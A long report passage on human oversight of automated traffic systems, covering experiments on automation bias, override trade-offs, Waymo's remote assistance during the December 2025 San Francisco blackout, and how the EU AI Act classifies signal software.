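Contracts may be the most useful of these. Most state agencies will buy AI from vendors instead of building it, according to LTRC, Louisiana's transportation research centre, which makes procurement an important means of control. A city's contract can specify what its reviewers must be able to see. California's transport department, Caltrans, already has a tool that links each answer to the data and policy behind it, though the tool isn't for timing signals. Caltrans engineers check each output before they act on it, according to the department's *Generative AI for California's Transportation Network*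 (2026).

### A review or a signature

An engineer's approval counts as review only if the engineer could have rejected the plan. Rejecting a plan takes enough time, relevant expertise and some information from outside the software's own report. The small changes in Boston seem well suited to this kind of review, because an engineer who knows the street can judge a shift of a few seconds and learns within weeks whether it worked.

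A complete plan for a whole corridor is harder to judge. Nobody can redo the optimiser's work by hand, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The engineer can still ask what the software was set to minimise, who will wait longest under the new plan, and what has changed nearby that is missing from the data. At the care home, an engineer who approved a 120-second cycle after reading a report on vehicle delay would have signed the plan without properly reviewing it.

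If engineers have accepted all 300 of the software's recommendations, either the software is excellent or nobody is reading them. A manager could find out which by adding a plan with a known mistake to the review queue and removing it before it reached the street. Cities could also give each approval an expiry date, so that a plan doesn't stay in use after traffic has changed.

Even when a system adjusts signals live, a person can approve the limits it works within. The reviewer has to check the extremes, because the software may use them. If a system like Haidian's added 15 seconds to each of two greens in a 90-second cycle, lengthening the cycle to 120 seconds, a pedestrian who has ten seconds per cycle to start crossing would wait about 50 seconds on average instead of 36. An engineer could calculate this in a few minutes before switching the system on.

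## Experiments on people supervising automated traffic control

Engineers who approve signal plans and operators who watch them run both have to notice when the software is wrong. Experiments can measure how often people notice these errors, because the experimenters decide in advance which of the computer's suggestions will be wrong. Few such experiments concern road traffic. The most relevant are three from the University of Birmingham, and experiments in air traffic and rail control address some of the questions they don't cover.

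### Ramp signals and an unreliable adviser

The Birmingham experiments involve ramp metering, in which signals on a slip road limit how many vehicles can join a main road. Morar (2018), in *Coping with Unreliable Automation*, based the task on a control room in Grenoble, France. Operators there could switch the ramp signals on or off, but a fixed schedule set the rates. A European research project planned to add software that would adjust the rates, and operators would then have to spot its mistakes.

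The operators already had some experience with imperfect automation. Another program raised an alert when a camera showed a pedestrian or a stopped vehicle on the ring road, but it didn't account for scheduled maintenance and raised false alarms at maintenance sites. Operators checked the camera only the first time an alert came from a particular place. This saves time, but they could miss a real obstacle at the same place later.

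In Morar's first experiment, three Grenoble operators and 16 engineering students judged a computer's recommendations for changing the rate at a ramp. They had to accept a recommendation only if it fitted the traffic data and all four panels on the screen referred to the same ramp. Eight of the 32 recommendations met both conditions. The operators got 97%, 100% and 97% right, and three students did equally well. The other 13 students were good at spotting recommendations that didn't fit the data. But when a recommendation did fit, they noticed a panel showing the wrong ramp only about one time in eight.

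This was the easier error to find, since the students only had to compare four ramp numbers. Morar suggests that they expected the computer to fail at the difficult calculation and didn't think to check the simple part. A signal operator could likewise miss a detector that sends plausible counts from the wrong road.

Next, Morar varied how often the computer was right. Nineteen students each made 128 decisions, half with a computer that was right 25% of the time and half with one that was right 81%. They got no feedback. On average, they were correct about 90% of the time with the less accurate computer and 94% with the more accurate one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

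Students can average 94% overall and still do worse on the flawed suggestions, which are the cases that matter. With the better computer, each student saw 12 flawed suggestions in 64, and getting 6% of the answers wrong means about four mistakes. If all four were on flawed suggestions, the student missed a third of them. Morar's averages don't show whether that happened.

The last experiment compared a screen layout that spread the traffic data over several windows with one that combined them on the map. Twenty-four people with no experience of traffic management made ten decisions with each layout at each of three levels of reliability (20%, 50% and 80%). The combined layout cut the median time per decision from 14.3 seconds to about 10.

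Average accuracy was 84% with the least reliable computer, 86% with the middle one and 92% with the most reliable. Participants could always look up the correct response in a short table, so the extra mistakes presumably came from the computer's bad advice. With the combined layout, median accuracy was 95% at the highest reliability and 85% at the lowest, but reliability made no significant difference with separate windows. Morar suspects that people using the quicker, combined layout relied more on the computer.

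The journal version, *Ecological Interface Design, the Proximity Compatibility Principle* (2019), concludes that participants adapted to the computer's reliability even without feedback. The main evidence in the thesis is that participants agreed with the computer about 24%, 49% and 78% of the time when it was right 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. But someone who ignored the computer and got everything right would also have agreed with it 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. Morar correctly replies that the participants made mistakes, but they were right often enough to make the evidence weak.

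Even the best computer in these experiments was wrong about one time in five. People have much less reason to stay suspicious of software that is wrong one time in a hundred.

### A veto in the air and a closed platform on the railway

Air traffic control is a favourable test of the live veto, because controllers usually have minutes to judge a conflict between two aircraft. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, had software advise 16 students and staff at Delft University of Technology on keeping simulated aircraft apart. Participants had 30 seconds to reject the advice before the software carried it out, far longer than traffic signal operators would have for each choice of timings.

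In half of the test runs, one aircraft reported its position 7.5 nautical miles behind where radar showed it, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong. The participants knew that position errors could occur but still accepted wrong advice quite often, and two of them accepted it every time. Nobody let the 30-second countdown run out, so a longer one might not have helped.

Participants could steer an aircraft by hand only after the software had given advice about it. Many sometimes clicked "accept" just to get control, then did what they wanted, so counting accepted advice alone would overestimate how much they agreed with the software.

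Rail signallers are closer to city traffic signal operators, because they watch a whole network while software makes the routine choices. Unlike traffic operators, however, they have a timetable for every vehicle. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six experienced signallers from a large London signal box on a training simulator. Each did the same 30-minute task three times: setting every route by hand, using fixed paths that trains followed automatically, and leaving the routes to software that used the timetable. Halfway through, a platform closed at a busy station.

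The average performance score, which compared the trains with the timetable, was 75% by hand, 82% with fixed paths and 85% with the full software. The differences between signallers' scores were also smallest with the full software. When the platform closed, their workload on a nine-point scale rose from 1.8 to 3.7 with the software and from 4.4 to 5.5 by hand. Their workload was still lower with the software, but they suddenly had to take over work that it had been doing.

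The software's algorithms couldn't account for every kind of disruption, so the signallers limited what it could do with "reminders", electronic markers intended to stop anyone from sending a train onto a closed section of track. The software couldn't route trains past the markers either, so signallers could add them as they worked to block choices they didn't want.

### Why people miss the software's mistakes

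People supervising an automated system pay less attention when little goes wrong. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, calls this loss of vigilance well documented. It cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver was watching a television programme.

Balfe and colleagues saw a milder change in posture. With the full software, signallers spent an average of about six minutes of each 15-minute half sitting back and watching the screens, compared with about 20 seconds when they set routes by hand. They still responded when the platform closed, but a researcher had announced the closure, and signallers get no such announcement when software makes a bad choice.

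Automation bias can affect people who are paying attention. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) summarises an earlier experiment in which more reliable automation led to a larger loss of accuracy when it failed. The loss was especially large when the automation recommended decisions rather than only supplying information. People also did particularly badly at the first failure. If a city's signal software makes a serious mistake once a year, some operators will be dealing with their first failure each time.

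Laziness doesn't fully explain this bias. An operator who accepted everything from software that is right 99% of the time would also be right 99% of the time, which is better than the average student in Morar's experiments. But the remaining 1% may include the decisions the city employs an operator to make.

Operators can also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Balfe and colleagues didn't measure it, because rail signalling had no validated way to do so, but they suggest that the jump in workload partly reflects the effort of catching up. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe a measure from power grids called the "last time to decide", which is the deadline for an effect minus the time the action needs to work. If a queue will block a junction in six minutes and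 a new signal plan needs four minutes to shorten it, the operator has two minutes to decide. An operator who spends 90 seconds working out what the software has already changed has 30 seconds left to choose a plan.

Skill fades more slowly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can and leave people the remaining tasks, which are rare and difficult. People also lose the routine work on which they used to practise. New police officers in Shanghai, for example, may never regularly adjust signals by hand as their older colleagues did, but they could still have to take over when the software can't cope.

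Bainbridge also found it odd that an organisation installs automatic control because it does the work better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. She wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", because the operator can't verify in real time that the computer is following its rules and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

### When overriding does more harm than good

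Suppose that signal software flags 500 of its actions in a day for an operator to check, and five of them are wrong. In an eight-hour shift, the operator has just under a minute for each. If she overrides 80% of the wrong actions and 5% of the 495 right ones, she makes four good overrides and about 25 bad ones. Only about one override in seven is an improvement. Her overrides help overall only if the average benefit of a good one is more than about six times the average harm of a bad one.

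That may well be true at a junction where a good override lets an ambulance through and a bad one delays a few drivers by half a minute. It is less likely to be true where every override just moves delay from one road to another.

The same operator looks better or worse depending on the software:

| Wrong actions among the 500 | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Bad overrides per good one |
|---|---|---|---|
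| 50 | 40 | about 23 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4 | about 25 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | about 25 | 31 |

The table's figures depend on her staying equally alert when mistakes are rarer. If she became less alert and caught only two of the five, she would make about 12 bad overrides for each good one.

Choosing what to show her can help more than asking her to concentrate. If the software flagged only 50 actions, including all five wrong ones, she would make four good overrides and about two bad ones. But the software would have to detect when it might be wrong, and a system can be most confident when its data are bad.

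### The mistaken assumptions in the EDPS report

The EDPS lists a dozen mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Its examples mostly concern decisions about individuals, such as welfare payments and exam grades, but several of the assumptions apply to traffic control too.

In Morar's layout experiment, people with the same information made more mistakes when the automated advice got worse, which shows that automation can influence human judgement. Automated systems also don't always hand over control in unusual situations. The signalling software kept setting routes after the platform closed, and the signallers had to know where to stop it.

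The EDPS also warns against assuming that operators can override a system in practice. In Poland, employment advisers could change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but they had little time or training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The Delft participants had a working veto and no manager to discourage them from using it, but they still let many mistakes through, so being able and allowed to override a system is not enough to ensure that people correct its mistakes.

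The evidence on whether people and machines work better together is more mixed than the EDPS report suggests. The signallers did best with the most automation. Morar's students were right about 90% of the time with a computer that was right only a quarter of the time, but Morar didn't test them without it. Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a tool that detects conflicts between aircraft. According to Balfe and colleagues, the tool improved their performance only when it caught every conflict. It seems safest for a city to measure the benefit of a partnership in its own system, as Green also asked government agencies to do.

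High agreement with a system, such as engineers accepting every plan the software recommends, can mean that the recommendations are good or that people aren't checking them. Auditors of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this raises questions about how independently the officers judged. To answer them, an auditor needs to know whether the other 5% were the cases the system got wrong.

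Most of these experiments cannot test one assumption in the list, that operators want the right things. The EDPS describes a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than a biased one's and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A signal operator whose manager measures only vehicle delay may see nothing wrong with making pedestrians wait a long time to cross.

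### Interfaces, training and rotation

Borst and colleagues gave half of the participants highlighting that linked each aircraft to the area of the display it affected. These participants were significantly better at detecting and diagnosing the position error in complex traffic. They also rejected more wrong advice, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In one of the simpler scenarios, they took longer to respond because they looked at more aircraft.

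The researchers deliberately didn't teach the fastest way to use the highlighting. Only three of the eight people with the highlighting discovered that method, and two of those three rejected nearly all the wrong advice. One person without the highlighting did about as well, so the numbers are too small to prove much. The results still suggest that a city should budget for training along with new screens.

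Explanations have a poorer record. In some of Morar's trials, the computer gave a reason for its suggestion and students had to give one for their answer. Their median decision time rose from 6.0 to 9.5 seconds, but they were no more accurate, and with the better computer they were slightly less accurate. Because Morar introduced both kinds of reason together, having students give their own may have hidden some benefit from the computer's explanations. But the EDPS cites a study of 220 clinicians who chose worse antidepressant treatments when wrong advice came with a simple explanation.

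The EDPS suggests having people record their own judgement before they see the computer's. Morar also tested this, and it made no difference to accuracy. Recording a judgement first might matter more with software that is almost always right, because people would then have more reason to copy it.

According to research cited by the EDPS, people who experience failures during training show less automation bias afterwards. Signal operators could practise with failures such as a stuck detector or a crash that the software has assigned to the wrong road. To counter fading skills, operators need a separate exercise in which they run part of the network in a simulator without the adaptive software.

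Drills can also continue during normal work. At airports, threat image projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times, and screeners learn at once whether they found them. If a signal centre added 20 invented mistakes to the 500 flagged actions, about one action in 21 would be wrong instead of one in 100. The invented mistakes would have to exist only on the operator's screen. They would keep her alert and let the city estimate how many real mistakes she catches.

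A second operator could review each override before it takes effect, an arrangement known as the four-eyes principle. If the reviewer approved 90% of the good overrides and 20% of the bad ones, the four good and 25 bad overrides would fall to 3.6 and five, a much better ratio. But the reviewer wouldn't find the mistake that the first operator missed, and there may not be time for a review at a junction where the queue is growing.

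Rotating staff limits how long one person must keep watching. *Automate to illuminate*, by Trampitsch-Vink, describes how Austria's air traffic control company, Austro Control, uses live data to calculate fatigue risk and plan staffing. Useful indicators include controllers' time in position and the time since their last break. The article was written by one of the company's managers and gives no results. The EDPS report also mentions rotation, but mainly as a way to keep reviewers and auditors impartial.

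Most of these remedies take staff time, and saving staff is one reason to automate. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) listed staff reductions among the pressures for automation. After large staff cuts, a control room will find it hard to spare its remaining operators for simulator training.

### What laboratory studies leave out

Traffic control software makes mistakes too rarely for a short experiment. If it is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, only about one participant in 17 would see a mistake in a session of 60 decisions. Researchers therefore have to make the software worse than a city would accept, which probably makes participants more suspicious than operators are at work.

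Participants in these experiments also knew where to look. Morar's participants dealt with one ramp at a time, and the Delft software drew attention to each piece of advice. An operator with 1,000 junctions has to decide which one to put on the screen, and no experiment described here measured how well people do that. For both reasons, real operators may catch fewer mistakes than the laboratory results suggest.

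Other differences favour real operators, who know their streets and have colleagues to ask. Morar's three professionals did better than most of the students. But real operators work for hours at a time, while Morar's first task took two to five minutes. Balfe and colleagues warn that their half-hour runs may also have been too short to show the more complex effects of disruption. Measuring how operators' skills fade would take months or years.

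Every trial in the ramp experiments also had a correct answer. In a city, the operator may have to choose between drivers and pedestrians, and two competent people can disagree about whether the software was wrong.

The largest gap for signal control is that these experiments mainly tested how people judge individual decisions. Mussi and colleagues describe another arrangement that railways are exploring, in which supervisors review the software's performance and adjust its priorities and delay thresholds. This is much closer to how engineers supervise adaptive signals. To test it, researchers would have to give engineers weeks of results, hide a bad limit among the settings, and see whether anyone changed it.

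## The San Francisco blackout and the robotaxis that waited for human confirmation

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, stopped at dark junctions, and some waited there until a person in a distant office confirmed that they could go. The automated system here was the fleet of taxis, not the city's signals, which had lost power.

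Waymo's fleet is still a rare large-scale example of case-by-case intervention. When a car's software was unsure about a dark signal, a person had to confirm the decision before the car moved. The blackout tested whether people could answer such questions in time, whereas laboratory studies mostly measure whether they answer correctly.

### Why the cars asked, and why they stood still

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. But a car may still send a request for a "confirmation check", according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which Waymo published a few days after the outage.

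The request goes to remote assistance, a team of people who answer questions from driverless vehicles but don't drive them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these agents don't watch any car continuously. The car's software sends an agent a specific question and can use or reject the reply. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds each way from the American centres and 250 from those abroad, so distance adds almost nothing to the wait. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) lists four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only an American team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car.

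It makes sense for a car to ask a human about a single dark signal. The signal may have lost power, or a lorry may have hidden a lit lamp from the car's cameras. Asking usually takes little time, whereas treating the junction as a four-way stop could cause a crash if the other road still has a green light. A lawyer for Waymo said that early in its deployment the company had built in a bias towards asking, and that this had worked in smaller outages, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026) of a hearing on 9 January.

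The cars stood still while they waited for human confirmation because Waymo didn't want them to enter a junction when they shouldn't. This default is reasonable if the answer comes within seconds, but a car that waits ten minutes becomes an obstacle to traffic.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued that the default was wrong. Engineers say that a driverless car that can't continue should reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by parking at the kerb. Smith wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. Smith thinks a car arguably belongs in a lower class of automation, level 3 instead of level 4, if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't.

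### From noon to the next day

The times below come from two filings to the Commission, which regulates passenger services in California. Waymo (2026) submitted its account on 30 January. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on fire, police and emergency dispatch records.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
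| 12:00 | Signals start to go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation behind the outage and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal | Waymo |
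| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way | SFMTA |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold at 5:53 | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars | SFMTA |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out | Waymo |

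The backlog of requests can't explain everything, since the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge.

Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes after the surge began, and the reports peaked after that. Suspending a taxi service stops new trips but leaves hundreds of cars on the street, and they may have to cross more dark junctions to get home. Unlike a traffic signal, which can fall back on a stored timetable if it loses its central computer, a car also needs somewhere to go. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves.

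### Fewer than 1,500 cars

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds in which, by the Commission's definition, a car "cannot proceed" without outside help. That is about two stops per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car after the rest.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) also referred to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. Both mistook the number of stops for the number of cars, giving a figure almost double the size of the fleet in the area.

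Waymo adds that dark signals didn't cause all the stops. Some cars may have been stuck behind other vehicles or held up by erratic drivers, and only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at separate crossings, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no such stop.

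But the count leaves out every wait of less than two minutes, and a car that blocked a lane for an hour counts the same as one that paused for just over two minutes. At two minutes each, the stops add up to 53 hours of standing time, and the true total must be higher, perhaps many times higher.

### Two queues

At least three Waymo cars also directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

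SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals, including at least two by first responders. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks handled 62 retrievals and first responders handled two. City records show that first responders moved a car in at least four incidents. Keeping count was not a priority for anyone that evening, and SFMTA thinks its own figures are too low.

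The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stopped Waymo car blocked public transport, in one case delaying a transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's phone line for first responders, spending a total of two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. That day they also answered about 40% more emergency calls than usual. SFMTA accepts that the large majority of those emergency calls had nothing to do with driverless cars, and that the harm the cars did is hard to separate from the harm the blackout did.

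So the cars' requests for confirmation were waiting in one queue, and calls from people trying to report the cars were waiting in another. The phone line had been a problem before the blackout. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to it without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

### How a backlog grows

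Waymo hasn't published how many requests its staff received that night or how fast they answered, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 40 staff each clear two requests a minute, for a total of 80. If 120 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After 15 minutes it reaches 600, and the newest request waits seven and a half minutes.

Delays become serious well before that. After four minutes, the backlog is 160 and a new request waits two minutes, long enough to count as one of the Commission's stops. The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests fell to 60 a minute when the backlog reached 600, the staff would need another half hour to clear it.

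A company can easily miss this danger if it plans for ordinary days. Suppose 800 cars each send a request for confirmation once every 20 minutes, which makes 40 requests a minute. The requests have unrelated causes, such as roadworks or a badly parked van, so the number per minute will usually vary by only about six in either direction. A team that can handle 80 a minute therefore seems to have plenty of spare capacity.

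In a blackout, many cars send requests at the same time for the same reason. If each of the 800 cars now sends one every six minutes and 40 seconds, together they send 120 a minute. A year of ordinary records would not show that this could happen, because in those records the cars' problems almost never coincided.

At the January hearing, Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance doubted that any company could employ enough remote staff for emergencies, which by definition happen unexpectedly. In the example, 60 staff would be enough, but the extra 20 would have little to do for the rest of the year, and a larger fleet would need more of them. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the city's supervisors, its elected legislators, that the company analyses demand and can add remote staff to match, but it didn't do so quickly enough on 20 December.

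The order in which staff answer requests also matters. If they answer in order of arrival, a request from a car in front of an ambulance waits behind 600 others. A priority system could get it answered in about half a minute. Smith noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing a car at the back would not have helped until the one in front moved. Smith also suspected that poor handling of the queue can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo has since introduced a form of triage for operational problems, according to SFCTA.

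Even a prompt confirmation may be unreliable. An agent who has approved a hundred dark junctions in an hour has little reason to look closely at the next one. Agents also make mistakes when they are less busy. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless vehicle companies, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Waymo had assured the senator that its software can reject such advice, but the software didn't do so in this case.

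### One decision for a whole region

Waymo's filing describes two remedies. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals spike, so the company can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars there then have less need to request confirmation at a dark signal, because the blackout is a likely explanation for it.

In the invented example, the blackout causes 80 of the 120 requests a minute. If marking the region removed nine-tenths of those, the original 40 staff could easily handle the remaining 48 a minute.

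The region-wide mark replaces hundreds of confirmations with one decision about whether a district has lost power. This is closer to how engineers supervise adaptive signals, by setting the terms on which the software then decides alone. People can also make this decision more reliably, because they have five minutes to spend on it and can call the electricity company, unlike an agent looking at one junction through a car's cameras.

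The drawback is that a single mistake now affects every car in the region. A few blocks may still have power, and other signals may come back on during the evening. If the mark only adds weight to a reading that a signal is dark, the car will still obey a signal that it detects as lit. If the mark could overrule the cameras, a car might treat a working red light as a four-way stop. Waymo says that the mark gives its cars "more context", which suggests the first, safer design. The filing doesn't specify who must draw the boundary, keep it up to date and remove it when the power returns.

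### Too few people, or too many questions

Waymo argues that the event was new and severe, that the city had advised residents to stay at home, that the failed signals would have caused gridlock even without driverless cars, and that its fleet handled most dark junctions correctly. The company apologised in March for being so hard to reach, but said the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the Commission's new rules to address. It also cites its wider record in San Francisco, where, by its own figures, its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers.

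Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blamed the human part of the system. He said in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, that regulators had required one, and that less human involvement would be safer.

Riggs's view has some support, since a high share of the cars eventually drove on and so were physically able to continue. But the criticism of regulators seems misplaced. California's 2018 rules did require a communication link to a remote operator, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), but the link was for reporting the car's location and status and letting passengers talk to someone. Waymo says it chose to have its cars request human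 confirmation about dark signals. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. That may have happened to some of them, but a general loss of contact would have prevented the surge of requests that Waymo describes.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that the federal government should require companies to keep back-up remote staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. Both wanted to require further permits for companies whose fleets pass a certain size.

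These positions can be combined. Cars should need fewer confirmations for problems that a region-wide decision can cover, so that staff are free to help a car that is blocking a fire engine. An earthquake could also cut the connection to the cars altogether, and then neither extra staff nor a region-wide decision would help. Each car therefore also needs a safe place to stop and a way to get there on its own.

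### What Waymo kept to itself

At the January hearing, Judge Robert Mason asked whether even the number of stopped vehicles was confidential. Waymo's lawyer said it was, because anyone who combined it with a map of the dark signals could learn how heavily the company was using its fleet. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily disclosed the number of stops but kept its claim that similar figures could stay secret. It still didn't say how many different cars had stopped.

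On 17 February, it also disclosed that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per agent, but the ratio means little unless we know how often cars request help. If each car requested help once an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, an agent would be busy for about 22 minutes of every hour. At one request every ten minutes, the agent would have about 129 minutes of work per hour. All seven companies in the Markey report refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

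At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, what the ratio of remote staff to operating cars was, or when capacity would increase. The company has a commercial interest in keeping some of these figures private. But the city can't plan for the next blackout without knowing where the cars stopped and for how long, and it can't compare those stops with its ambulance records while Waymo's detailed reports to the Commission remain confidential.

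### The regulators' response

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. Its new rules, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of the message. The DMV can now limit a fleet's size or where it operates, and it sets standards for remote staff. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. They were only partly a response to the blackout, because the state had passed the law that led to them in 2024.

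The rules also require a report whenever a car becomes immobilised in a traffic lane, covering how long it stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several cars stopped together. But a car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. That definition would have excluded more than 96% of the 1,593 stops on 20 December. A car could wait 20 minutes for a confirmation, hold up a bus and then drive on without appearing in the DMV's figures.

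The Commission has done less about outages. In May, its staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), issued by the staff in August, approved the company's expansion into more of California. San Diego's public transport operator had objected, citing the blackout, but the staff ruled that road safety was a matter for the DMV. San Francisco had asked the Commission to make companies write emergency plans scaled to their fleets and test them with the city. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, covers permits, airports and the disclosure of operating areas, but not outages or remote assistance.

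By then driverless cars had blocked traffic in the city again. On 4 July, more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for the fireworks, and several of the cars stalled in traffic lanes despite advance planning and a restricted zone. Some reportedly ran out of battery, and tow trucks took up to four hours to remove some of them, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The traffic signals hadn't failed this time, so marking a region as blacked out wouldn't have helped.

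Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state to make companies share live data with the city, keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes and prove through testing that their cars can handle large events. Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reported that Congressman Kevin Mullin had proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. In November, the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways over a different problem, its cars' encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

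Waymo could test its remote assistance without a crowd or any cars on the street. It could replay the requests of 20 December to its staff as if the fleet were twice the size, and measure how long the last car would wait.

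## What the EU AI Act and Montana law require

The European Union and Montana have both passed laws on AI in critical infrastructure. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and stop a signal system that counts as high-risk. Montana's bill originally required a way to switch AI off and return to human control, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it. In both places, the law's definitions determine whether it covers a city's signals.

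### When a signal system is high-risk

Most duties in the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) concern high-risk systems. Some fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and others on the deployer, the body that uses it under its own authority. A city that runs its signals with a vendor's software would be a deployer. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic.

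The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, explains that list. Under the draft, an AI system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly is high-risk. A control system that exchanges data with road users and gives some of them priority is also high-risk, because its failure could cause gridlock, obstruct ambulances or make crashes more likely. Software that analyses live traffic but does not itself trigger any changes is not high-risk.

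The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) says that even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Secure Privacy. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

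The example of adjusting traffic lights is less decisive than it looks, because a vendor could use other parts of the same draft to dispute it. The Commission excludes systems that merely optimise performance, and vendors sell most signal software to reduce delay. The Commission also wants assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. At a junction, the roadside controller and the conflict monitor would prevent most of the collisions that faulty area-wide software might cause.

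Since the draft came out, the European Union has narrowed the legal term "safety component" through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July. Software used solely for performance optimisation or service efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Whether a signal system is high-risk now depends almost entirely on that exception. Suppose a fault gives a busy main road only its minimum green for an hour. No vehicles collide, but an ambulance may be stuck in the queue. The Commission's draft guidelines count obstruction of emergency services as a danger, which suggests that the system is still high-risk. A vendor would reply that the queue caused the delay, and that queues also form when the software works properly. The Commission will have to address this argument in the final guidelines.

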